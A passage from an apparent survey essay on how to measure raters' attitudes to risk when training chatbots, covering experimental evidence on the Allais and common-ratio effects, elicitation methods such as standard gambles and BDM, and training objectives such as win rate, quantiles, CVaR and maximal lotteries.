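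Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and two colleagues objected that many participants had probably mistaken the mirrors for lotteries. Simonsohn explained the criticism on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. Three quarters of participants had made at least one error in the training questions. Among the rest, the median person valued mirrors at or close to their true worth but still showed the pattern in lotteries.

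Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the training questions were meant to correct misunderstandings, so an early error did not mean that someone was still confused later. He also showed that the *average* valuation of mirrors still followed the pattern among people who had made no errors, and that mistakes in mirrors still predicted behaviour in lotteries. Both sides may be partly right. A typical person who understands the task can value a mirror correctly, while other people's errors are still lopsided, and about three quarters of them go in the direction that prospect theory predicts.

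Neither side's data covered the Allais or common-ratio patterns. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) studied the common-ratio effect with a similar method. It tested participants' understanding directly by requiring them to fill in, for each option, the probability of drawing each colour of ticket and the payment it would bring. In the main experiment, with 999 participants, people chose a sure amount over a gamble 74% of the time. When the researchers cut the chances of both payments to a fifth of their original values, the share choosing the formerly sure amount fell by 15 percentage points.

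The common-ratio effect was larger among people who filled in the tables correctly, at 15 points against 8, though it should have been smaller if it came from misreading the odds. The researchers also made riskless versions of the tasks, in which participants worked out two fixed payments from formulas. The effect appeared there too, but it became much weaker once the researchers removed confusion about whether the task involved risk. This suggests that Oprea's explanation doesn't extend to most of the common-ratio effect, although Bernheim and colleagues warn that people who filled in the tables correctly may still have made other mistakes.

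However, people who understand the odds can still choose noisily. If all the participants had been alike and had maximised expected utility with Bradley–Terry errors, cutting the chances to a fifth would have reduced 74% to about 55%, and the actual figure was about 59%. Bernheim and colleagues have good evidence that most participants knew what they were choosing between, but they deliberately leave open whether their effect contradicts expected utility. The drop alone does not show that anyone had the kind of attitude to risk that prospect theory describes.

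Almost none of this evidence comes from people rating model responses. Participants in these experiments chose between or valued sums of money, usually with the exact probabilities shown. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's example about offensive text is closer to the subject, but they used it to argue about what a company would want and didn't measure how raters respond to such mixtures.

Even with money, people's apparent attitude toward risk can depend on how they are asked. In *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, Schneider and Shor (2016) presented the same gambles in three ways. The most common choices followed the Allais pattern, but the most common prices matched the gambles' average payments, and the most common happiness ratings were cautious throughout. Raters who choose between policies could likewise appear to have a different attitude toward risk from raters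 who name a price or give a mark out of ten. We don't know how large these differences would be for text, or whether they would go in the same direction.

### Whether it is rational to weight risks

Someone might understand the axioms, make no errors and still reject independence. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that such a person can be rational. Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* has the same form as rank-dependent utility, but its function $w$ expresses how much a person cares about improving the better possibilities compared with securing the worst. The person need not misjudge probabilities, and may know that a chance is exactly 90%.

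For instance, let $w(p)=p^2$, which is a cautious attitude, and let \$0, \$1 million and \$5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. In Allais's first choice, the safe option is worth 1. The risky option gives at least \$1 million with probability 0.99 and \$5 million with probability 0.10, so it is worth $0.99^2+0.10^2\approx 0.990$. In the second choice, the safer option is worth $0.11^2\approx 0.012$ and the riskier one $2\times 0.10^2=0.020$. This person therefore chooses as most people do, and she is not confused about the odds. Producing the common-ratio effect would take a weighting function of a different shape, because reducing two probabilities in the same proportion leaves the ratio of their squares unchanged.

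According to Buchak, beliefs and utilities don't settle how to pursue one's goals. Two people can agree on how good and how likely each outcome is, and one can still reasonably put more weight on how badly things might go. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate this with Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as at a mediocre one, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. Nate tries for the fashionable restaurant and Kate books the mediocre one. An expected utility theorist would say that Kate must have misreported her utilities, whereas Buchak can accept her report and call her cautious.

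Defenders of expected utility often reply that the outcomes have been described too coarsely. They argue that going home with nothing is worse after turning down a sure million than when it was likely all along, because the first brings regret. If we treat these as two outcomes with different utilities, the Allais choices are consistent with the axioms. This may accurately describe what some people feel, but it would not help developers much. A harmful error would need one score when the chatbot could safely have said "I don't know" and another when every available policy was dangerous, but raters who compare single responses see the same text in both cases.

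A second reply is that people who don't maximise expected utility can abandon their own plans. The rater above preferred B to a 90% chance of A, but preferred a 22.5% chance of A to a 25% chance of B. She might first face a 75% chance of C, and choose between B and the gamble only if she avoids it. Beforehand, she would plan to take the gamble, because that gives her a 22.5% chance of A rather than a 25% chance of B. If she avoids C, she faces the original choice and prefers B. She would then abandon her plan although nothing unexpected has happened, and she might even pay in advance to stop herself. Someone who maximises expected utility never has this problem. Buchak responds that a cautious person can foresee her later choice and take it into account, and that having to do so is a drawback of her attitude but doesn't make it irrational.

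Expected utility theorists also argue that someone who keeps refusing good gambles will almost certainly end up worse off in the long run, as in Aumann's example of a thousand repeated choices. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a developer whose chatbot answers millions of unrelated questions. It is less persuasive for a patient who asks one question about an operation, and it fails for the developer too if a single flaw makes the chatbot give the same harmful answer to everyone.

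## Asking raters about gambles and about sets of responses

Researchers who want to know which of two policies a rater prefers can state the odds of each response and ask her to choose between the gambles. They can also show her samples from both policies and ask which policy is better, or ask her to compare one set of responses with another. These methods need fewer assumptions about how choices between certain outcomes relate to choices between gambles, but they demand more of the rater, who has to understand probabilities or judge a whole policy from a few examples.

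### Finding the point of indifference

In a *standard gamble*, researchers offer a rater a choice between the honest "I don't know" (B) for sure and a gamble that gives the correct answer (A) with probability $p$ and the harmful error (C) otherwise. They vary $p$ until she is indifferent. If she maximises expected utility, that value of $p$ equals $u(B)$ on a scale where $u(C) = 0$ and $u(A) = 1$.

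The quickest search halves the range each time. If she keeps B when $p$ is 50%, the next question uses 75%, and seven answers narrow the range to less than one percentage point. But the search can't recover from a mistake. Suppose $u(B)=0.80$ and the log-odds of her choice are 20 times the gap in expected utility, as in the earlier example of the common-ratio effect. At 75% she wrongly accepts the gamble 27% of the time. All later questions then use probabilities below 75%, so the search never reaches 80%.

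Economists use several other procedures:

| Procedure | What the rater does | Main difficulty with texts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | Chooses between B and a gamble as $p$ changes | Needs very fine probabilities if C is terrible |
| Certainty equivalent | Finds a sure outcome as good as a fixed gamble | A response of the right quality may not exist |
| Price list | Chooses in every row of a table as the odds or the sure amount change | The range of the table can influence where she switches |
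| Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism | States her indifference point, then receives a randomly drawn offer | She has to understand why honesty pays |

Certainty equivalents suit money because researchers can adjust the sure amount penny by penny. With texts, they could at best rank a series of responses and find which two the gamble falls between.

A price list shows all the questions at once. In a list that Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002, one lottery pays \$2.00 or \$1.60 and the other pays \$3.85 or \$0.10. The chance of the higher prize rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the tenth. A risk-neutral person picks the first lottery in the first four rows and then switches to the second, while a more cautious person switches later. Anyone who switches back and forth has made a mistake or misunderstood the task.

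Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak devised their mechanism in 1964 to reward honest answers. In a version for probabilities, the rater states the lowest $p$ at which she would take the gamble over B. A computer then draws a probability $q$ at random. If $q$ is below her number, she gets B. Otherwise, she gets the gamble with probability $q$ of A. If she states 90% when her true indifference point is 80%, a draw of 85% leaves her with B although she would have preferred the gamble. If she states 70%, a draw of 75% leaves her with a gamble she likes less than B.

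This argument for honesty depends on expected utility. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed in 1987 that people who violate the independence axiom can have a reason to misstate their indifference points. The earlier rater with $u(B)=0.8$, who weights probabilities by Tversky and Kahneman's formula, is indifferent between B and the gamble at about 95%, which already overstates $u(B)$. If she treats the draw and the gamble as one combined lottery, her best answer is about 98%. A developer who used that answer would require 49 correct answers per harmful error, whereas her true indifference point implies 19 and her utility of 0.8 implies 4.

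### Gambles whose prizes are texts

Experimenters usually carry out one of a participant's choices, picked at random, to give her a reason to answer carefully. Researchers can do this with some texts. For example, a programmer could submit a bug she needs to fix and receive an answer drawn from the lottery she chose, where C is a plausible fix that wastes an hour. But no responsible researcher would give a patient a 5% chance of dangerous medical advice. Questions about the most harmful outcomes therefore have to be hypothetical, even though attitudes to risk matter most for those outcomes.

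A rater who won't receive the response is also judging a risk for somebody else, and she may be more or less cautious than she would be for herself, so the instructions have to specify whose risk it is. They also have to specify exactly what C is, because two raters with the same attitude to risk will state different indifference points if one imagines a wrong date and the other imagines a fatal dose.

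Gambles can also be used to compare the value of improvements on different prompts, which comparisons of responses to one prompt cannot do. Suppose a chatbot would give a user a dull holiday plan and a dangerous medical answer. She can choose either a 50% chance of getting a lively plan instead or a 1% chance of getting a correct medical answer instead, with nothing else changed. If she is indifferent, the medical improvement is worth 50 times as much to her as the holiday improvement. This calculation assumes expected utility, but it allows the value of one answer to depend on the other.

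### Estimating utility from inconsistent choices

People also contradict themselves when they choose between lotteries. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, by Bo Chen and Jia Liu, cites an experiment in which people's choices were consistent about 75–85% of the time. Instead of relying on a single search, Chen and Liu fit a utility function to many choices at once. They assume that a person picks lottery $W$ over lottery $Y$ with probability

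$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[u(W)]-\mathbb{E}[u(Y)]}{s}\right),$$

where $s$ measures how noisy her choices are. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with expected utilities in place of the scores of single responses. The method looks for the $u$ and $s$ that make her observed choices as probable as possible.

Expected utility is linear in the utilities of the outcomes, so the log-likelihood is concave if we treat the ratios $u/s$ as the unknowns. Requirements such as "more money is better" or "the person is risk-averse" become linear constraints. This makes the problem a convex program, so a computer can find the best fit without getting stuck at a merely local optimum.

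With $N$ different amounts of money and $K$ well-chosen questions, the error in the estimated function is of order

$$\frac1N+\sqrt{\frac NK}.$$

The first term comes from drawing straight lines between the amounts in the questions, and the second from noise. If the amounts stay fixed, asking four times as many questions halves the second term. Adding new amounts makes the curve finer but requires many more questions.

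Researchers must also vary the questions. Suppose they ask a rater thousands of times whether she prefers B or a 90% chance of A, and she picks B 73% of the time. Her log-odds of picking B are about 1, which fits both $u(B)=0.95$ with $s=0.05$ and $u(B)=0.91$ with $s=0.01$. Researchers can tell these two cases apart by changing the probability, but not by repeating the same question. Chen and Liu prove that the error may never reach zero if the questions are too similar.

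The method was tested only on a simulated person. With 200 amounts and 1,000 sufficiently varied questions, the largest error in $u/s$ averaged 0.154, although the true values ran only from 0 to 0.1. The simulated person's nearly random choices help explain this large error. Even when one lottery was as much better as it could possibly be, she picked it only 52.5% of the time. Real people are much more consistent, so the method should need fewer questions for them.

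A rough calculation for chatbot responses is more encouraging. If a rater has $s=0.05$ and the questions stay close to her indifference point, researchers can estimate $u(B)$ with a standard error of about 0.02 from 25 answers, or about 0.01 from 100. That is precise enough to distinguish a rater who would accept one harmful error per four correct answers from one who requires nineteen correct answers per error, but not to distinguish Ann, whose indifference point was 99%, from someone whose indifference point is 99.9%. That would take more than a thousand answers, because the two utilities differ by only 0.009.

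The convex program would also accept comparisons of single responses, since a sure outcome is a lottery with only one possible result. Choices between A and B and between B and C are varied enough to satisfy the conditions of the proof. But the estimate of $u(B)$ would then come entirely from the assumed formula for noise, with all the problems of inferring a scale from mistakes. Evidence from gambles depends much less on that formula. If errors are equally likely in both directions, the rater picks B half the time when $p$ equals $u(B)$, whatever the shape of the noise. This point doesn't move if the rater presses the wrong button in 1% of questions, but the same slips in ordinary comparisons could hide how bad C is.

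### When a more cautious person looks bolder

Researchers who study money often assume a formula for utility as well as for noise. One popular choice is *constant relative risk aversion*, where utility is $x^{1-a}/(1-a)$ and a higher $a$ means more caution. Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, show that this can produce absurd predictions. In their example, Anne has $a=0.8$ and relatively little noise, and Bob has $a=0.3$ and more noise. Both choose between a sure amount and an even chance of two other amounts:

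| Sure amount or gamble | Anne picks sure amount | Bob picks sure amount | Anne, all amounts tripled | Bob, all amounts tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$8, or \$4 and \$12 | 60% | 57% | 62% | 65% |
| \$10, or \$4 and \$16 | 65% | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| \$14, or \$6 and \$22 | 64% | 63% | 68% | 77% |

Anne is more cautious at the original stakes, as we would expect. But when the stakes triple, the model predicts that Bob will pick the sure amount more often than she does, which Sung and Wincelberg call a *reversal*. It happens because tripling the amounts multiplies Anne's utility differences by $3^{0.2}\approx 1.25$ and Bob's by $3^{0.7}\approx 2.16$. In the noise formula, Bob's larger utility difference counts as a much stronger preference for the sure amount than before.

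Sung and Wincelberg prove that reversals occur for any two people with different values of $a$, even under flexible models of noise in which each person has her own noise distribution and the amount of noise varies continuously from one pair of lotteries to another. In general, for a more risk-averse person A and a less risk-averse person B, reversals are unavoidable exactly when the ratio $u_B''(x)/u_A''(x)$ has no upper limit. Some other families of utility functions, such as certain sums of two exponentials or two powers, keep the ratio bounded. With these functions, reversals are avoidable, but they can still happen if A's choices are much noisier than B's.

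This problem doesn't arise when researchers estimate $u(B)$ separately for one list of responses, because the list has no stakes to triple. It could arise if they measured caution on trivial prompts and used a formula to predict caution on medical ones. Noise can also make a less cautious rater look more cautious. Suppose Ann and Ben choose between B and a 50% chance of A. Ann's indifference point is 99%, but her choices are very noisy ($s=0.5$), so she picks B 73% of the time. Ben's indifference point is 60% and his $s$ is 0.02, so he picks B more than 99% of the time. A developer who counted safe choices would conclude that Ben is more cautious. Asking about several probabilities would show that he switches to the gamble at a much lower probability than Ann does.

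### From small stakes to large ones

In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin gave another reason not to extrapolate. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing \$100 or winning \$110 however rich she was, which seems only mildly cautious. If she maximises expected utility with a concave utility function for wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing \$880 or winning a billion dollars.

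To see why, divide her possible wealth into steps of \$110. Each time she refuses the bet, it shows that the \$100 below her current wealth matters more to her than the \$110 above it. Because her utility is concave, each step must then be worth less than 10/11 of the step below it. If the first step above her current wealth is worth 1, all the steps above it together are worth less than

$$1+\tfrac{10}{11}+\big(\tfrac{10}{11}\big)^2+\dots=11.$$

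Utility losses grow with each step down in wealth. The first step lowers utility by more than 1.1, the next by more than 1.21, and all eight steps together lower it by more than 12.5. An \$880 loss therefore outweighs any possible gain.

Hardly anyone is that cautious, so mild caution about small bets probably has some other cause. Rabin suspected loss aversion. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter, 2006) summarises a reply by James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj, who argue that the problem affects expected utility over total wealth but not over income. Rabin's argument combines refusals at many levels of wealth, and a person who evaluates each bet as a separate change in income doesn't connect those refusals. Abandoning expected utility may not help, since *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to general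 alternatives.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to chatbots, because responses don't come in equal steps of \$110, but it is still a reason for caution. A rater might refuse an even chance of a slightly better or slightly worse poem. Fitting a smooth curve to many such refusals could suggest that she would rather have a useless medical chatbot than accept any risk. To learn how she feels about dangerous advice, researchers should ask her about it directly, even if the question has to be hypothetical.

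### Judging whole systems

Researchers can let raters sample a lottery instead of describing it to them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed this in 2022 as *system-level probabilistic assessment*. Each annotator reads several outputs from two systems and answers a question like "what is the % chance that system X is a better writer than system Y?" The researchers average the answers and test whether the result differs from 50%. Each annotator decides how to combine the texts, and some might go by the typical text while others go by the worst, so the researchers don't need a formula to turn judgements of single texts into a judgement of the system.

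They tested the method on four sizes of GPT-3, from the smallest, Ada, through Babbage and Curie to the largest, Davinci. They recruited 100 crowdworkers and kept the 90 who followed the instructions. Each read stories by all four models and by people, in response to the same five prompts. For comparison, each also rated one story by each writer from 1 to 5. The researchers expected larger models to beat smaller ones, people to beat Ada, and no difference between people and Davinci:

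| Comparison | Average stated chance that the first writer is better | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ada and people | 42% | −0.82 |
| Babbage and Ada | 69% | +0.64 |
| Curie and Babbage | 63% | +0.32 (not significant) |
| Davinci and Curie | 58% | +0.24 (not significant) |
| People and Davinci | 54% (not significant) | −0.39 |

The stated chances matched all five expectations, although the first was significant only at the 10% level. The ratings matched two. This result favors system-level questions, but some of the advantage may come from extra reading, because annotators had read five stories by each writer when they judged the systems and rated only one. The experiment also didn't involve dangerous mistakes, so it cannot show how annotators weigh a rare disaster against a better typical story.

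A second experiment is more informative about how people think of systems as lotteries. Annotators compared images from two versions of the image generator DALL-E, one of which scrambled the words of each prompt. They rightly became more confident as they saw two, four and then eight images from each version, but they were also surprisingly confident after seeing only one. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suspect that people who see a single image fail to imagine how much the others might vary, and they recommend showing at least four. If raters of chatbot responses think the same way, they may treat one good answer as evidence of a reliable chatbot.

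Many annotators also had trouble with probabilities. The researchers asked each annotator how likely the first version was to be better and how likely the second was, and excluded anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110%. After this and two other checks, only 29 of the 60 annotators remained. Standard gambles would presumably confuse some of the same people.

The method shows which system people prefer but not by how much. An average of 58% could mean that everyone is slightly inclined towards one system, or that most people are unsure and a few are certain. This limitation, which the paper acknowledges, makes it hard to decide whether a better system is worth a higher price.

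Cost also limits how developers can use this method. The story experiment paid each person \$5 to read 25 stories and give ten answers in about 20 minutes, or about 50 cents per answer. Comparing five pairs of systems cost roughly \$500 in total. A developer choosing between two finished chatbots can easily afford that, but reinforcement learning adjusts a policy thousands of times, and nobody could run such a survey after each change. At the same hourly rate, a half-minute question about an explicit gamble would cost about 12 cents, and 25 of them about \$3. Whitfill and Slocum's labels, which state an amount of money, take only slightly longer to collect than ordinary comparisons but don't measure attitudes to risk.

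### Training on sets of responses

Comparisons of sets can also enter the training objective itself. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, start from the observation that some flaws don't appear in any single response. If a user asks for a random digit, 7 is as good an answer as 3, but a model that always says 7 is broken. They therefore extend direct preference optimisation (DPO) to pairs of sets. With $k$ responses in the preferred set and $k$ in the rejected set, the loss is

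$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\hat r(x,y_i^{\text{pref}})-\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\hat r(x,y_j^{\text{rej}})\right),$$

where $\hat r$ is the same implicit reward as in Kahneman–Tversky optimisation. With $k=1$ this is ordinary DPO.

Models trained on sets were usually more varied. When asked for random numbers, the model trained on sets spread its answers more evenly than the DPO model on 80% of prompts. The other tests used images of people in various occupations and short stories:

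| Measure | DPO | Version for sets |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two images show different genders | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Chance that two images show different races | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Distance of story genres from an even spread (lower is better) | 0.170 | 0.126 with $k=3$, 0.142 with $k=5$ |
| Story quality out of 14, as judged by GPT-4o | 10.6 | 10.7 with $k=3$, 11.5 with $k=5$ |

None of these labels came from people comparing sets. Wang and colleagues either built the preferred sets to be varied, for instance by including every combination of two genders and three races, or took them from a stronger model. When GPT-4o labelled the sets instead, the advantage of comparing sets disappeared. The researchers conclude that sets help mainly when labels are noisy, because a stronger model's responses are more reliably better when averaged over a set than when compared one at a time.

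The method scores a set by averaging the scores of its members. This average is the expected utility of drawing one response from the set at random, so labels on sets could teach a model any attitude to risk that an expected utility maximiser can have. Suppose a rater compares a set of ten Bs with a set of nine As and one C, knowing that a user will receive one response at random. The first set scores $u(B)$ and the second 0.9, so her choice shows whether $u(B)$ is above or below 0.9.

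However, an average can represent only expected-utility preferences. If a rater likes a set with a 3 and a 7 better than two 3s or two 7s, no scores for the digits fit her preferences, because the average for the mixed set always lies between the averages for the other two. The same applies to a company for which one offensive response ruins a set, however good the rest is. The derivation of the loss has the same limit, since it is exact only if the true value of a set is a sum of values for its members. The models became more varied even though no score measured variety, because training raised the probability of every member of a varied set. To represent these preferences, a reward model would have to score the whole set as a unit.

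How the rater interprets the set also matters. If she imagines ten users who each receive one of the responses, then nine As and one C means that one person is certain to get hurt, and she may judge the set by whether it is fair to that person. If she imagines one user who receives one of the responses at random, that user has a 10% risk of getting hurt. Someone could accept one and reject the other, so the instructions need to specify which is meant.

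### Failures that samples miss

Raters who judge from samples can't react to failures they don't see. If a policy gives a harmful error 1% of the time, five responses contain no error with probability $0.99^5\approx 0.95$. A rater needs 299 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If the error occurs once in a thousand responses, she needs 2,995. In the story experiment, reading cost about 20 cents per story, so these samples would cost about \$60 and \$600 per rater.

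Having many raters doesn't necessarily help. Suppose everyone has $u(B)=0.995$. They should all prefer a policy that always says "I don't know" to a policy that gives the correct answer 99% of the time and the harmful error 1% of the time, since the second has an expected utility of 0.99. If 90 raters each see five responses from both policies, about 86 of them see five correct answers from the second policy and conclude that it is better. They outvote the four or so who see an error.

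Averaging can do better than voting. If each rater could report the utility of every response she sees, the average over many raters would be close to 0.99 for the risky policy and 0.995 for the safe one, so the safe policy would win. But ordinary ratings from 1 to 5 aren't utilities that reflect attitudes toward risk, and the scale may not go low enough to show how bad the error is. System-level questions avoid choosing a scale but make rare failures harder to notice.

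Developers could instead search for failures, estimate how common they are from thousands of automated tests, and tell raters the result. A rater might read one harmful error and learn that it occurs in 1% of conversations. She wouldn't need to find the error herself, but the question would again involve a stated probability.

### Described and experienced risk

People treat stated and sampled probabilities differently. Psychologists often study this with what *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* calls a "computerized money machine". A participant sees two buttons, and each click shows a random payment from one of two lotteries. In one version, she can click as often as she likes without winning or losing anything, then makes a single choice that counts. Researchers compare her choice with the choices of people who instead read the amounts and probabilities.

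People's choices can reverse depending on whether they read about a gamble or learn about it from experience. Most people who read about \$3 for sure and an 80% chance of \$4 take the sure amount. *Decomposing Intolerance of Uncertainty* reports that most take the gamble when they learn about the same options by clicking. People tend to give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they experience them. In this example, the rare event is the 20% chance of winning nothing.

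Small samples explain part of this difference. About a third of people who click the risky button five times see it pay out every time. In a 2018 meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people, Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Ralph Hertwig found that reliance on small samples was the largest cause of the difference, but that some of it remained when they practically eliminated sampling error. Rare events can't be the whole explanation either, because *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (2011) found a difference even for gambles with equally likely outcomes.

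Raters could therefore seem cautious or bold depending on how developers present the same policy. If they read that a chatbot makes a harmful error in 1% of conversations, they may give the error too much weight, but if they chat with it for an afternoon, they will probably give it too little. Users mostly learn about a chatbot by using it, while a safety team that reads test results learns about it from a description. *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* (2024) describes a similar contrast with vaccines. Parents read about rare side effects and may overestimate them, while doctors rely on the many vaccinations they have seen and may underestimate them.

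These experiments used money, so we don't know how large the difference would be for chatbot responses. Developers could measure it by telling one group of raters the error rate, letting a second group sample responses, and showing a third group a sample with errors at exactly the true rate. If the third group agreed with the first, the second group's boldness would come from errors it never saw, and developers could correct it by showing larger samples. If the third group were still bolder than the first, developers would have two different measurements of raters' attitude to risk and would have to decide which one the chatbot should follow.

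## Choosing the attitude to risk in the training objective

Developers have to train the chatbot to maximise something, even if they can't agree on which measurement to follow, and any objective that ranks policies contains an attitude to risk. Standard training maximises the expected score, so it is neutral towards risk on whatever scale the reward model uses. According to the fifth answer, designers choose an attitude to risk whether they mean to or not, so they should choose it openly.

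### Four objectives

Policy 1 always gives B, the honest "I don't know". Policy 2 gives A, the correct answer, 90% of the time and C, the harmful error, 10% of the time. Developers could compare them by any of these measures:

- Expected score: the average score of a policy's responses.
- Win rate: the probability that a response from one policy beats a response from the other.
- Quantile: the response at a fixed position when we line up a policy's responses from worst to best, such as the median or the response 5% of the way up.
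- Conditional value at risk (CVaR): the average score of the worst share $\alpha$ of a policy's responses.

Suppose C scores 0, A scores 1 and B scores $b$, and raters never make mistakes:

| Objective | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | $b$ | 0.9 | Policy 1 if $b>0.9$ |
| Win rate | 10% | 90% | Policy 2 |
| Median | B | A | Policy 2 |
| 5% quantile | B | C | Policy 1 |
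| CVaR, worst 20% | $b$ | 0.5 | Policy 1 if $b>0.5$ |

In the last row, the worst 20% of policy 2's responses are half errors and half correct answers, so they average 0.5.

All of these objectives except win rate are special cases of rank-dependent utility. For a quantile at level $\alpha$, the weighting function $w$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $p=1-\alpha$. For CVaR, $w$ is 0 up to the same point and then rises linearly to 1. A developer who picks one of them therefore picks a weighting function for everyone who uses the chatbot.

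### Win rate

Policy 2 wins nine comparisons in ten however bad C is, because a disastrous response counts as one loss, the same as a slightly worse one. If raters make no mistakes, any policy that gives A more often than C beats policy 1. A developer who maximises win rate would therefore accept a policy that sometimes recommends a fatal dose of a medicine, as long as it gives correct answers slightly more often.

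*Preference learning made easy* (2025) proves that a model evaluation must be a form of win rate to respect both raters' preferences and how often each response occurs. This still leaves a choice of objective, because the theorem allows any increasing function $h$ to transform each win probability before averaging. If $h$ is the log-odds and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average is the difference in expected scores, so standard training also maximises a form of win rate.

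The choice of $h$ can determine which policy ranks higher. Suppose again that A beats B in 73% of comparisons and B beats C in 98%. A policy that gives A 75% of the time and C otherwise beats policy 1 in about 55% of comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.23. It is therefore better than policy 1 by plain win rate and worse by expected score. The theorem doesn't determine which $h$ to use, and choosing one means choosing an attitude to risk.

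Some people may choose between lotteries by asking which is more likely to give the better outcome. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) cites a 2018 experiment by Butler and Pogrebna that found significant evidence of this. But the rule conflicts with the common-ratio effect, in which people usually switch from the safer option to the riskier one when both chances are reduced by the same factor. For someone who prefers A to B and B to C, the rule favors a 60% chance of A, with C otherwise, over a sure B. If we cut both chances to a quarter of their size, leaving a 15% chance of A or a 25% chance of B, the option with B wins 21% of comparisons, the option with A wins 15%, and the rest are ties. The rule therefore switches from the riskier option to the safer one.

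### Quantiles

Finding the response at a given quantile requires only the ranking of responses. If we take the cube root of every score, the same response is still 5% of the way up the ranking. Bellini and Peri (2021), in *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles*, describe a 2009 theorem by Chambers that uses this property to characterise quantiles.

To see why the property is so restrictive, suppose a rule gives each policy a single value, and that transforming all the scores transforms this value in the same way. If the value lay strictly between the scores of two neighbouring responses, we could stretch the scale between them without changing the score of any of the policy's responses. The value should then stay the same, but the stretch would move it. The value must therefore equal the score of one of the policy's own responses, and an average usually doesn't. Win rate also needs only a ranking,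 but the theorem doesn't apply to it because it compares policies in pairs instead of giving each one a value.

Developers who use a quantile still have to choose its level, because the raters' ranking is compatible with every level. At any level up to 10%, policy 2 gets the value of C and ranks below policy 1. At any higher level, it gets the value of A and ranks above policy 1.

A quantile also ignores a lot of information. At the 5% level, a policy that makes harmful errors 6% of the time is as bad as one that makes them 60% of the time, and a policy that makes them 4% of the time gets no penalty. Bellini and Peri study a more flexible family called *Λ-quantiles*, in which the level can differ between outcomes. For example, a developer could allow up to 1% of responses to be harmful errors and up to 30% to be no better than "I don't know". A policy's value is the worst outcome at which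 it exceeds the limit. The developer doesn't have to assign scores to outcomes, but does have to choose several limits instead of one.

### Von Neumann winners and maximal lotteries

Win rates can go round in circles. Suppose we add a partly correct answer, D, which the rater ranks between A and B. Consider three policies:

| Policy | Correct (A) | Partly correct (D) | "I don't know" (B) | Harmful error (C) |
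|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Bold | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Middling | 0% | 60% | 0% | 40% |

The silent policy beats the bold one 60% of the time, and the middling policy beats the silent one 60% of the time. But the bold policy beats the middling one, winning 40% of comparisons, losing 36% and tying the rest. This cycle is the *Steinhaus–Trybula paradox*, and it arises even though a single rater ranks the four responses consistently.

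When no policy beats all the others, some mixture of policies will still beat or tie with each of them. In machine learning this mixture is called a *von Neumann winner*, and in voting theory a *maximal lottery*. If $M_{ab}$ is the number of people who prefer response $a$ to response $b$ minus the number who prefer $b$ to $a$, then $\pi$ is a maximal lottery if

$$\pi^{\top}M\,\pi'\ge 0\quad\text{for every }\pi'.$$

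We can think of this as a game in which two players each pick a policy, and the player whose policy gives the better response wins. The maximal lottery is a strategy that no opponent can beat on average.

For the three policies above, the solution is to use the silent policy with probability 1/11 and each of the others with probability 5/11. The resulting chatbot makes a harmful error about 45% of the time, although the developer could have used a policy that never makes one. Anyone who thinks a harmful error is much worse than an "I don't know" would find this mixture a terrible choice, even though it is the best by win rate.

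Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, recommend maximal lotteries as a goal for training and prove that Nash learning from human feedback approximates them. They focus mainly on disagreement between people. In their example, two people rank red above green and green above blue, while three rank blue above red and red above green. Standard training favours red, because red's Borda count is 7 and blue's is 6. A maximal lottery always returns blue, the majority's favourite. Removing green doesn't change the maximal lottery's answer, but it makes standard training switch to blue. If majorities prefer red to green, green to blue and blue to red, a maximal lottery divides the probability among the three colours.

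These are advantages when people disagree mildly about taste. But the majority's favourite wins even if it is merely nice for three people out of five and disastrous for the other two.

Brandl and Brandt's main theorem gives a deeper justification for maximal lotteries and makes their assumption about risk explicit. They look for a method of combining people's preferences over lotteries that treats everyone equally, respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant alternatives. They don't require preferences over lotteries to be transitive. If there are at least five outcomes and people can rank them in any order, only one method satisfies these conditions, and a maximal lottery is a best choice under it. However, the method exists only if everyone prefers whichever lottery is likelier to give them the better outcome. Two people who rank the outcomes the same way must then have the same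 preferences over lotteries, so Ann and Ben, who rank the responses identically but differ in caution, can't both belong to the group.

People may also judge a random policy by something other than its win rate. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two policies for a self-driving car, one comfortable and one fast, in which 60% of people prefer the comfortable policy. An even mixture, which picks one of the two at random for each comparison, should beat the comfortable policy only 45% of the time. Yet a majority in the example prefers the mixture to either policy, perhaps because it does acceptably well on both comfort and speed.

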